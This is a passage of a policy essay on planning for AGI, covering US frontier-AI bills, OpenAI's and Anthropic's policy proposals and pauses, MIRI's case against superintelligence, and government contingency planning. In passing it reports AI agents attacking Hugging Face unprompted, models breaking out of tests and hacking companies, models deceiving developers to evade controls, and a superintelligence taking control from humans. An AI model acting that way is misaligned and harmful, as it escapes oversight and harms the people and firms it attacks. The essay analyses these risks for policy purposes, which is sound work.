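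A law can allow for this by specifying who decides instead of what they must decide. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act, a bill now in Congress, for doing so. Under the July 2026 version, the government would license private organisations to judge whether each very large developer's safety procedures were adequate, and their standards could change as the technology did. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on the judgement of those organisations, which may want to keep their customers happy.

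Having no rules can also slow the adoption of AI. The White House itself blames slow adoption in fields such as health care partly on distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". For example, a hospital may sensibly delay using an AI system if it does not know who is liable when the system misses a tumour.

The strength of the argument about China depends on the kind of delay. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies are six months ahead. A single six-week pause leaves them four and a half months ahead. A rule that delays the training of every new generation by a month eliminates the lead after six generations, if Chinese companies do not slow down as well. A testing rule that applies only to public release does not shorten the lead inside the laboratory, although it may reduce sales. Retraining office workers does not delay AI development at all. The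 China argument is therefore a serious objection to repeated unilateral slowdowns, though an agreement that slowed both countries would avoid it. It has little bearing on most of what people mean by planning.

China can also catch up without any American delay. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the diversion of its chips to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known of it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The Action Plan had called for agencies to explore ways of checking the location of advanced chips. Such checks protect the American lead, but they require slow administrative work that an impatient government is tempted to skip.

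Whether societies adapt well after the fact depends on how fast the change comes. They adapted to electricity over decades, but did much worse with Chinese imports after 2000. *The China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016) found that wages and employment in the most exposed parts of America stayed low for at least a decade, even though economists had long expected displaced workers to move or find other jobs. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, draws a similar lesson from social media. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he writes that Congress let the companies regulate themselves and "failed on social media (and still are)". Late adaptation may still be tolerable if the harm is unemployment that a later Congress can relieve, but it is no use against lock-in.

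### Has planning slowed anything?

There is very little evidence that planning for AGI has slowed its development. The White House criticised President Biden's 2023 order on AI because it "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", a complaint about rules that did not yet exist. In July 2025 the White House also proposed asking businesses which current federal rules were holding AI back. This was reasonable, but it suggests that the administration had not yet identified those rules itself.

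The Action Plan is much more specific about delays in construction. It says environmental permits make it "almost impossible" to build data centres and power plants at the required speed, and that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s. These may be excellent reasons to reform permits, but they are unrelated to anyone's preparations for AGI.

The clearest recent slowdown is Anthropic's delay to its next model, and policies for life after AGI had no part in it.

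This evidence is weaker than it may look, because the United States has done too little planning to show how much extensive planning would slow AI development. Some of the measures now before Congress would slow companies down, and at least one is meant to. It is fair to conclude that studying, training and preparing for emergencies barely slow development, while licensing and limits on AI research could slow it considerably and need a stronger justification.

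### The same complaint from critics of the companies

Other people call planning for AGI a distraction from the harm that AI does now. In March 2023, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues replied to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. They warned against being distracted by a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" when companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power.

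Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this question in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present effects or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about public concern, but it doesn't settle what happens to research budgets or legislators' time, where a dollar or an hour spent on one thing can't be spent on another.

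In American policy, at least, the neglect of present harms has causes other than planning for AGI. In a plan that doesn't address AGI, the White House told the government's standards institute to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, so planning for AGI can't have displaced them. The White House did ask in the same plan for standards to help courts detect deepfaked evidence.

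Narayanan and Kapoor have a more fundamental objection, which is that planners are preparing for the wrong kind of event. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of AI methods from the making of useful products, and both from the long business of organisations changing how they work. Progress on methods can be very fast while the last stage stays slow, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis made by Epic, a medical records company. It did well in the company's own tests, but in real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. "Normal" technology can still be as important as electricity. They mean that its effects would arrive over decades and that people would stay in control, much as they have with earlier technologies. (Vance, who would have no time for most of their policies, also chose an industrial comparison: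 Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*, report his speech under that phrase.)

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, drastic measures against superintelligence could do harm by concentrating AI in a few approved companies. They prefer resilience, meaning a society able to absorb many kinds of shock, and they want governments to collect better evidence about how people use AI and what goes wrong. Their approach is still a form of planning, and while it counts against licensing, it supports incident reports and much of the work the Action Plan gives to the Labor Department.

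Scott Alexander, a blogger who works with the AI Futures Project, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that adoption was already faster than the theory allows, because professionals were using chatbots in risky work without waiting for their institutions. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI". They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it came and spread soon. Much of their remaining disagreement is about when that might happen, so the "normal technology" view is a weak reason to dismiss planning altogether.

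The evidence from 2026 is mixed on Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow adoption. The Riemann proof is a major advance, but they can reply that it did not immediately change hospitals. Their theory is weakest inside the AI companies. A company that uses AI to do AI research is its own customer, has no patients to protect and can change its methods in a week. If an intelligence explosion starts, it will start there, and slow adoption elsewhere won't prevent it.

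### What changed in 2026

In mid-September 2026 President Trump remained opposed to regulation and Congress had reached no consensus, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Two weeks later the White House agreed with the companies that they would police themselves. The administration had come to office promising to clear the way for builders, yet by early December, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, its approach amounted to approving advanced models before their release. A White House body called the SI Force had also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

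Public opinion gave politicians a reason to act. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, titled its October 2026 survey *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. A poll for Transformer, the newsletter in which Hashim and colleagues write, found that voters want the next president to support a slowdown. These results make it harder to claim that the public is impatient for AI and that planners are standing in the way, though they don't prove that AI is moving too fast or that voters support any particular bill.

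By 4 December there were three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, the most advanced models at any given time. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. This is a large change from June, when Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an early draft from two House members, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, that would have overridden state laws for three years.

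That draft became the FRONTIER Act, which mainly prepares for accidents and for failures of a company's own controls. The July version would have made developers report "critical safety incidents". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defines these as including the theft of a model, loss of control over one, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Officials would have had 180 days to write the main rules. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presented the July bill as a way to keep up with AI "without undermining American innovation", partly through a single national standard. Trahan's revised version would no longer override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. The bill has no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least demanding of the three.

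The MONITOR Act, which Schiff has introduced in the Senate, would guard against dangerous models by requiring approval before release, with testing by independent organisations. Schiff had asked in September whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel as we hurtle towards AGI", so he at least is legislating with AGI in mind. His bill would write the administration's current practice into law, so that a later president could not simply end it.

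The SAFE AI Act comes closest to preparing for an intelligence explosion. Its sponsors are the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, and it is the only one of the three with support from both parties. They released an outline in November and a discussion draft on 2 December, and were still asking for comments. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says "No industry gets to police itself" and points to models that had broken out of tests and hacked other companies.

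Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast companies' models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The China argument applies most directly to this proposal, because a limit on capability growth would cause repeated delays and bind only companies that the United States can regulate.

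The provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe all aim to keep models safe. They don't cover who would own the most capable systems, or how people would live if those systems did most of the work. Congress is preparing much more for the arrival of very powerful AI than for life after it.

The proposals are also late. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in June 2027, which would be quick, those measures would apply from December 2028. In 2026 Amodei thought his "country of geniuses" was one or two years away, so by his forecast it would already have been at work for some time.

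## Plans written by the companies building AGI, and the charge that they legitimise the race

The companies building AI have written about much of what the bills in Congress leave out. OpenAI has proposed a national wealth fund and a four-day week, and Amodei has published ideas on subjects ranging from drug approval to autonomous weapons. Nathan Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, argues that the companies are making these proposals because politicians lack the imagination to.

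Some people think the companies racing to build AGI should not be the ones to write the plans for living with it, because this could make the race look settled, or even responsible. The strength of this legitimation objection depends on what the companies expect, what they want from governments and what they promise to do themselves.

### OpenAI's plans of 2023 and 2026

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out, Altman published OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He used AGI to mean systems generally smarter than humans, and expected progress to continue well beyond that, perhaps very quickly once AI could speed up its own development. He argued that a gradual transition would be safer than a sudden one, so OpenAI would release systems along the way so that people could get used to them. He wanted major governments to know about training runs above a certain size, and hoped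 for a "global conversation" about how to govern AGI and share its benefits.

Altman also listed some real constraints on OpenAI. The company had capped what its shareholders could earn, and the nonprofit that governed it could cancel the company's obligations to them if safety required it. Under its charter, OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first and start helping it. Altman added that companies like his should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems.

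Scott Alexander was not reassured by OpenAI's plan, and in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* he compared it to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists wanted as soon as climate change became a real threat. He wrote that a company that wanted society to adjust gradually would wait until people had adapted to one system before releasing the next. Instead, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and was about to announce GPT-4. Each advance also used up time that alignment researchers needed. Forecasters on Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which left eight years instead of twenty, though Alexander thought they had overreacted.

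Alexander still welcomed the commitments and wanted OpenAI to make them firmer. The charter said OpenAI might help a rival that had, for example, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Alexander asked who would judge the odds and who would decide which rivals counted as safety-conscious. OpenAI dropped the cap on shareholders' returns when it restructured in 2025.

Bashir (2023) made a quite different complaint in *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet*, arguing that fundamental limitations in the technology behind ChatGPT stood in the way of AGI. That case is much harder to make now.

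By April 2026 OpenAI was planning for superintelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when they use AI. Its global affairs team set out proposals in the 13-page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026), which Altman compared to the New Deal. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI wants higher taxes on large capital gains and on companies' profits from AI, and trials of a 32-hour week at full pay. Only the most advanced models would need audits. Governments would prepare plans for containing a dangerous model that had leaked or started copying itself. If AI caused mass unemployment, extra benefits and training vouchers would start automatically when certain indicators crossed a threshold, and end when conditions stabilised. That is a good design because Congress wouldn't have to pass a law in the middle of a crisis.

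The largest proposal is a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and the firms that use AI, and pay the returns to every citizen. OpenAI left open the most important detail, which is where the money would come from. Altman has suggested elsewhere, as Gardels notes, that companies above a certain value hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. If the fund kept all these shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years (1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 0.22).

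OpenAI itself promised much less. It offered research grants of up to $100,000, up to $1 million in credit for using its models, and a workshop in Washington to host discussions. It described the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", and had received more than 400 responses by June. Altman said publishing early would give people time to debate before decisions became urgent, IT Brief UK reported.

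Policy specialists had mixed views of the paper. In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026), Soribel Feliz, a former adviser on AI in the US Senate, said she had heard all of the paper's ideas at Senate forums in 2023 and 2024. She thought they were reasonable but that OpenAI had not explained how to carry them out. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, thought the paper was a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones and liked its suggestions on audits and incident reports.

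### From "Machines of Loving Grace" to a slowdown

Amodei's best-known essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), is about what could go right. He imagined AI fitting fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. He also wanted democracies to form a coalition and keep ahead of their rivals. The essay did not commit Anthropic to anything. The physicist Max Tegmark called the coalition strategy a delusion, arguing that the winners of such a race would be unable to control what they had built. Amodei later explained, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that he had wanted to give people "something inspiring to fight for".

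Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, is mostly about what governments should do. He expected AI to become the main source of any nation's military and economic power, so that a country three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He wanted the United States to regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. Independent testers would check them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks.

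For workers, Amodei proposed tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which makes up the difference when somebody has to take a lower-paid job. He thought that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, governments would probably need to support a large part of the workforce, perhaps through a basic income. He would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's own.

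Anthropic promised substantial funding for its proposals on testing and jobs. Amodei said that Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy was part of the reason he had not asked for binding rules sooner. He said that fixed requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the work of complying with that policy. A company can revise a voluntary policy when this happens, but a law is much harder to change. This is a fair argument for being careful with laws, but outsiders can't rely on a policy that the company is free to revise.

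By September Amodei wanted to slow down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked. Amodei argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because looking for dangerous behaviour in models then was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two would be valuable now because researchers could learn a great deal from current models.

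Amodei's November essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", sets out five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. They would have to improve safety before passing certain levels of capability, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the wait to prevent a loop in which each model builds its successor without human involvement.

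Anthropic has done some of this without a law requiring it. Outside evaluators already work inside the company. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and delayed the main training of its next model from November to January.

### How a plan could help the race along

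A company's plan could legitimise the race by making AGI seem inevitable, by moving the debate from whether to build it to how, by winning people's consent with promises of future benefits, or by serving the interests of the company that wrote it.

Both companies come close to calling AGI inevitable. In 2023 Altman thought it neither possible nor desirable to stop its development forever, though few people ask for a halt that long. Amodei rules out even a pause. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what is profitable and companies follow the money. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues made a similar point in their reply to the 2023 open letter, when they objected to the idea that people must "adapt" to a "seemingly pre-determined technological future". (So a document need not come from an AI company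 to attract this criticism.)

Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is a real reason to doubt that a pause would work. But he also runs one of the few companies that would have to stop, so when he says that stopping is infeasible, he makes a pause a little harder to achieve.

Amodei writes that he came to see the question as "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*", and most of what follows is about how. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that good choices can make the risks very small. Häggström points out that Amodei's options include "abandoning altogether the project of building something that might well kill us all".

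Company plans have not ended the debate over whether to build superintelligence. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who once ran a language model alignment team at OpenAI, said that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The plans may have had more effect in Congress, where all three serious bills concern how companies should build advanced AI, but legislators had plenty of other reasons to start with that question.

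The charge about benefits fits the wealth fund best. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, argues that the fund would in effect enrol every citizen in an AI mutual fund and tie social programmes to the industry's success. If so, voters would lose money whenever a government slowed the industry, and might vote against governments that did so. The fund would hold a broad mix of investments, though, which would weaken this effect. Salvaggio also notes that OpenAI moves straight from giving schools and libraries access to AI to asking for more energy infrastructure. But people who lose their jobs to AI will need an income whatever OpenAI's motives are.

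Critics most often say the companies gain from their own advice. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that OpenAI was "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out". Karpf says all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require the whole industry to do the testing Anthropic already does. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called OpenAI's paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He meant that the ideas need enormous political effort, and without it they mainly make a lack of regulation look better.

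A company can benefit from a good proposal, so its interest alone proves little. OpenAI would have to pay a tax on AI profits. It counts more against a company if it opposed ideas that it later recommends. OpenAI's paper calls for audits and incident reporting. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, included both, and Salvaggio recounts that OpenAI opposed it and lobbied the governor to veto it, which he did. OpenAI could reply that it wanted federal rules or disliked the details. Calvin told Goldman that Leading the Future, a political fund whose biggest donor is Brockman, had campaigned against the politician who wrote New York's AI safety law.

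Some of these critics are fairly sympathetic. Velasco thinks OpenAI's paper deserves to be taken seriously and is right that governments are behind. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but they both object to letting the companies have the last word.

### The case for not building superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, thinks nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead it, argued this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

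They start from the fact that developers train an AI system instead of writing its goals, and nobody can yet tell what it will want by examining the billions of numbers inside it. Many different goals could produce the same good performance in training. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar provided energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners that provide none. A superintelligence could end up with goals just as far from what its makers intended. Whatever its goals, more resources and no interference would help it achieve them, so it would have a reason to take control from humans. It would also be able to do so, and people would not get a second attempt.

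The argument is weaker on how badly the goals would go wrong. A system's goals can be imperfect without requiring it to get rid of people. Developers can also practise on weaker systems, and Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system too weak to take over is a poor guide to one that could. The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to both sides, since the agents did things nobody intended, and people found out in time to learn from it.

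The case against building superintelligence does not depend on disaster being nearly certain, which MIRI's argument does not show. Few people would let a company build a power station with a 15 to 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, and Amodei has repeatedly given those odds for AI, according to Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

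The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The statement gives an aim and two conditions, but not who would enforce the ban or how anyone would measure a consensus. MIRI's treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is much closer to a plan. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks AI chips, bans research that leads towards superintelligence and checks that members comply. People could still use current AI. MIRI's researchers admit that the political will for this does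 not exist, so they face the same complaint that Feliz made about OpenAI, that they know what they want governments to do but not how to get them to do it.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that American companies should pause AI research as soon as possible, which would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then try very hard to agree on a slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a slowdown in the United States alone cannot be enough. His proposal is evidence against the claim that opponents of superintelligence have no plan.

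Some critics want OpenAI or Anthropic to stop without waiting for anybody else. They call this SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Häggström supports it, on the principle that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. Alexander has written against it.

Dearnaley illustrates Anthropic's side with hypothetical numbers. Suppose superintelligence goes well 80% of the time if Anthropic builds it, and 60% of the time if a rival does. If Anthropic would win the race, and its rivals would carry on without it, stopping would lower the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 60%.

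Those are big assumptions. If Anthropic has only an even chance of winning, staying in the race gives a 70% chance of a good outcome. Suppose there is a probability q that the others would stop too, and that a general halt counts as a good outcome. Stopping then gives a 0.6 + 0.4q chance of a good outcome, which is better than 70% if q is above one quarter. (The even chance and q are illustrations, not Dearnaley's figures.) Whether Anthropic should stop alone therefore depends largely on how likely it is to win and how likely others are to follow. Anthropic's leaders have an obvious incentive to overestimate their chance of winning and underestimate the chance that others would follow.

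### What defenders of the plans can reply

The companies would keep developing AGI without these plans. OpenAI's researchers would have trained the same models even if its policy staff had never written about a wealth fund. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down together.

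This reply is mostly right about the documents, but Anthropic's strategy involves more than publishing them. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a good practice and attracts recruits with it, which leads rivals to copy it. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice attracted them. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into the race to build AGI as well as the race to the top, and that the "top" is still woefully inadequate. So Anthropic adds to the race, by its own account, and has to show that its influence on safety makes up for it.

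Defenders can also reply that if OpenAI kept its expectations to itself, it would still be making decisions that affect everyone, and legislators would know less about them. Gardels wants politicians to turn OpenAI's ideas into policies for the general interest. Velasco wants the same conversation to continue without OpenAI in charge of it. The reply is a good defence of publishing, but it is hard to reconcile with campaigning against legislators who try to take up the subject.

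A plan can also include conditions for stopping, which would answer the charge that it assumes AGI will be built. The companies have done little of this. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its approach if the balance of benefits and risks shifted "at some point". Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Neither statement specifies what evidence would be enough. A company could, for example, promise to stop training if its evaluators caught a model sabotaging safety research, and name the people who would decide when to resume.

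### Would the document change what the company does?

It is hard to tell from the text alone whether a company's plan serves to legitimise the race, because a sincere plan and a cynical one can contain the same sentences. A better test is whether the company would act differently if it had never published the plan. The evidence is strongest when the plan makes a specific promise that requires the company to give something up and that outsiders can check.

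OpenAI's 2026 paper mostly fails this test. The grants and the workshop are real commitments, but they are tiny for a company of OpenAI's size, and the paper leaves nearly everything else to governments. Leicht suggested that the AI industry could pass by putting its lobbying money behind the policies. Anthropic has at least promised to fund the campaign for its own policies.

A plan needs more than specific promises, because companies may not keep them. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling superintelligence. According to Salvaggio, the team got 1 to 2%, on ageing hardware, before OpenAI dissolved it.

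Anthropic's embedded evaluators do better, because they let outsiders see inside the company. Karpf doubts that they can stay independent, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 and an evaluator earning a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. He also notes that supervisors work inside banks only because governments require it. Amodei's November proposal would partly meet this objection by requiring evaluators by law, but somebody would still have to pay them enough to stay.

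The training delay is the hardest case. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Anthropic has postponed one training run, but its researchers can keep improving algorithms with the models they already have. The run that starts in January should therefore produce a better model than a November run would have. The delay may lose Anthropic six weeks of sales from that model but give the world less than half a week of extra time.

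By this measure the less-noticed 14-day wait matters more. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Using the AI Futures Project's latest model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström got 84 days by assuming six more generations of models and no progress during each wait, which he knew was generous. Even the 60-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would gain only about four months, well short of the "extra year or two" he hoped for in September.

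Amodei said the training pause was meant to improve the next model's alignment and the security around it, so days of delay may be the wrong measure of its value. If thieves would have stolen the model in its first month and now can't, the six weeks were worthwhile even if AI progress as a whole barely slowed.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether that is happening. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered if the pause was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished training some models and had other work for its computers anyway. A reply suggested that somebody would blow the whistle on a fake pause. The evaluators inside Anthropic could provide stronger evidence by reporting what the company had planned for November and what it did instead.

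The delay does not seem to have worried investors. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. Share prices move for many reasons, but this is at least a reason not to take the delay as proof of sacrifice. It also shows how a modest safety measure can be good for business. The ABC News headline, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), gives no indication that the delay might last only 2 or 3 days.

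So the delay only partly passes the test. Assuming the November run was real, Anthropic changed what it was doing, but it had decided to do so before Amodei published the essay. January will be more informative. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*). If the work is unfinished and OpenAI is still training, waiting longer will be considerably harder for Anthropic than the first six weeks were.

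## Contingency planning by governments and proposals to the United Nations

Governments will have to deal with the results of whatever Anthropic decides in January, and they can't choose when the next breakthrough comes. They can still prepare through contingency planning, which means deciding in advance who will do what if an event occurs, without needing to predict whether it will.

### Preparing without a date

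Governments usually prepare for disasters by listing what might go wrong, estimating how likely and harmful each event would be, and preparing most for those that score highest. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, call this approach "predict-then-act" and argue that it suits AI badly, because experts disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive and new abilities can appear abruptly.

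The method can fail even with a familiar threat. Britain's risk register had an influenza pandemic at the top from 2008 to 2020, but the pandemic that came was caused by a coronavirus that people could spread without symptoms, which planners had not prepared for. The British assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. Under that rule, an official who expected AGI in 2030 could not add it to the register until 2028.

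Mengesha and colleagues prefer an alternative, "monitor and adapt". Officials imagine many futures, look for abilities that would help in many of them, and build those first. They also agree on signs that would make them revise the plan. People who expect AGI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2050 can agree that one department should lead the response to a crisis.

In the early 2000s, American defence planners moved from preparing for a particular enemy to asking what their forces must be able to do against many possible ones. In 2009 the Federal Reserve tested whether 19 large banks could survive a recession deeper than most forecasters expected. Ten of them had to raise about $75 billion in extra capital, without anyone having to prove that the deeper recession would happen.

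Dutch flood planners work out how much sea-level rise each defence can withstand and how long its replacement would take to build. They then monitor sea level and start building while there is still time to finish. This is the most attractive of the precedents but also the least like AI, because the sea rises slowly and a gauge can measure it, whereas AI progress may speed up and has no single measure.

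### How capability-based planning works

Mengesha and colleagues start with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class they choose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intends the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers. This makes it harder for planners to fill the library with threats they already fear. Of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities from the 2000s, 12 were about terrorism, and the list was skewed towards terrorism too.

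The next step is to list 65 capabilities a government might need. Each combines an action with a target, such as containing an AI system already in public use. For each scenario, raters judge whether each capability would be needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also score how much it would help and how much damage it would do, each from one to three.

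A government then chooses a rule for turning the ratings into priorities. A cautious government could count only capabilities whose only downsides are the money and effort they take, while another might count only those that would change the course of a crisis. A capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets the rule, so one that meets it in 7 of 28 scenarios scores 0.25.

In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule, because they help in most crises. They rarely end a crisis, though, so when only decisive measures counted, mobilising institutions fell to 0.04, and containing AI systems in public use led with 0.32.

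The pilot also compared what each crisis would require with what a government could improvise. The shortfall was 36% for cyberattacks and 38% for biological threats, where existing agencies could do some of the work, and 57% for concentration of power. In one scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", no capability on the list was indispensable. The team suggests that the list may be missing something, or that an emergency response may not be able to solve the problem.

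Because the ranking hardly changed from one rule to another, Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could start before it has agreed on how much risk to accept. It could name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check that the institution has contacts at the AI companies and allied regulators. The evidence for this is thin, since the researchers did the rating themselves and many of these capabilities have never been used by any state. That weakness hardly matters for such inexpensive steps, but a government shouldn't buy anything expensive based on these scores.

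The method also has gaps that the team acknowledges. It measures what a crisis would require, not what any particular country has, and it doesn't specify when to act. The choice of four classes limits what planners can find, and none of them is mass unemployment.

### Triggers and "no regret"

Sarma and colleagues want agencies to have responses ready in case AGI arrives soon. Their signals for when to act include automated AI research and AI that completes several-week software projects without help. If progress is fast, a yearly review will be too slow, so they want monitoring closer to how financial firms follow markets.

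They are wary of thresholds that trigger automatic responses. AI systems have passed professional examinations and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy barely changed, partly because people disagreed about what each result meant. Mengesha and colleagues have a similar worry about the thresholds in AI companies' safety policies. So reaching a threshold of ability should probably lead to a meeting rather than an automatic response. Automatic responses make more sense for unemployment, which statisticians already measure and governments already know how to relieve, at least for a while.

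Sarma and colleagues also give the case against preparing too heavily for short timelines. They cite the familiar objections that it distracts from present problems and leads to hasty rules, and point out that people can use a small chance of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending. In response, they propose starting with investments that are useful no matter when AGI arrives, such as training officials to understand and test AI.

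RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* uses the term "no regret" investments for those that societies could benefit from whether or not a new risk materialises. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports on a forum at the US Capitol where participants also looked for "no-regrets" actions the government could take.

"Low regret" would be more accurate than "no regret", because the money could always have gone to something else. Authors also define the term differently. Under Mengesha and colleagues' rule, a capability can count as no-regret even if using it has significant, but not severe, side effects. A minister who hears that a measure is "no regret" should ask which definition the adviser is using.

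### A worked example: office work

If demand for office work in the United States fell sharply and five million people (a hypothetical figure) lost their jobs within a year, the unemployment rate would rise by about three percentage points.

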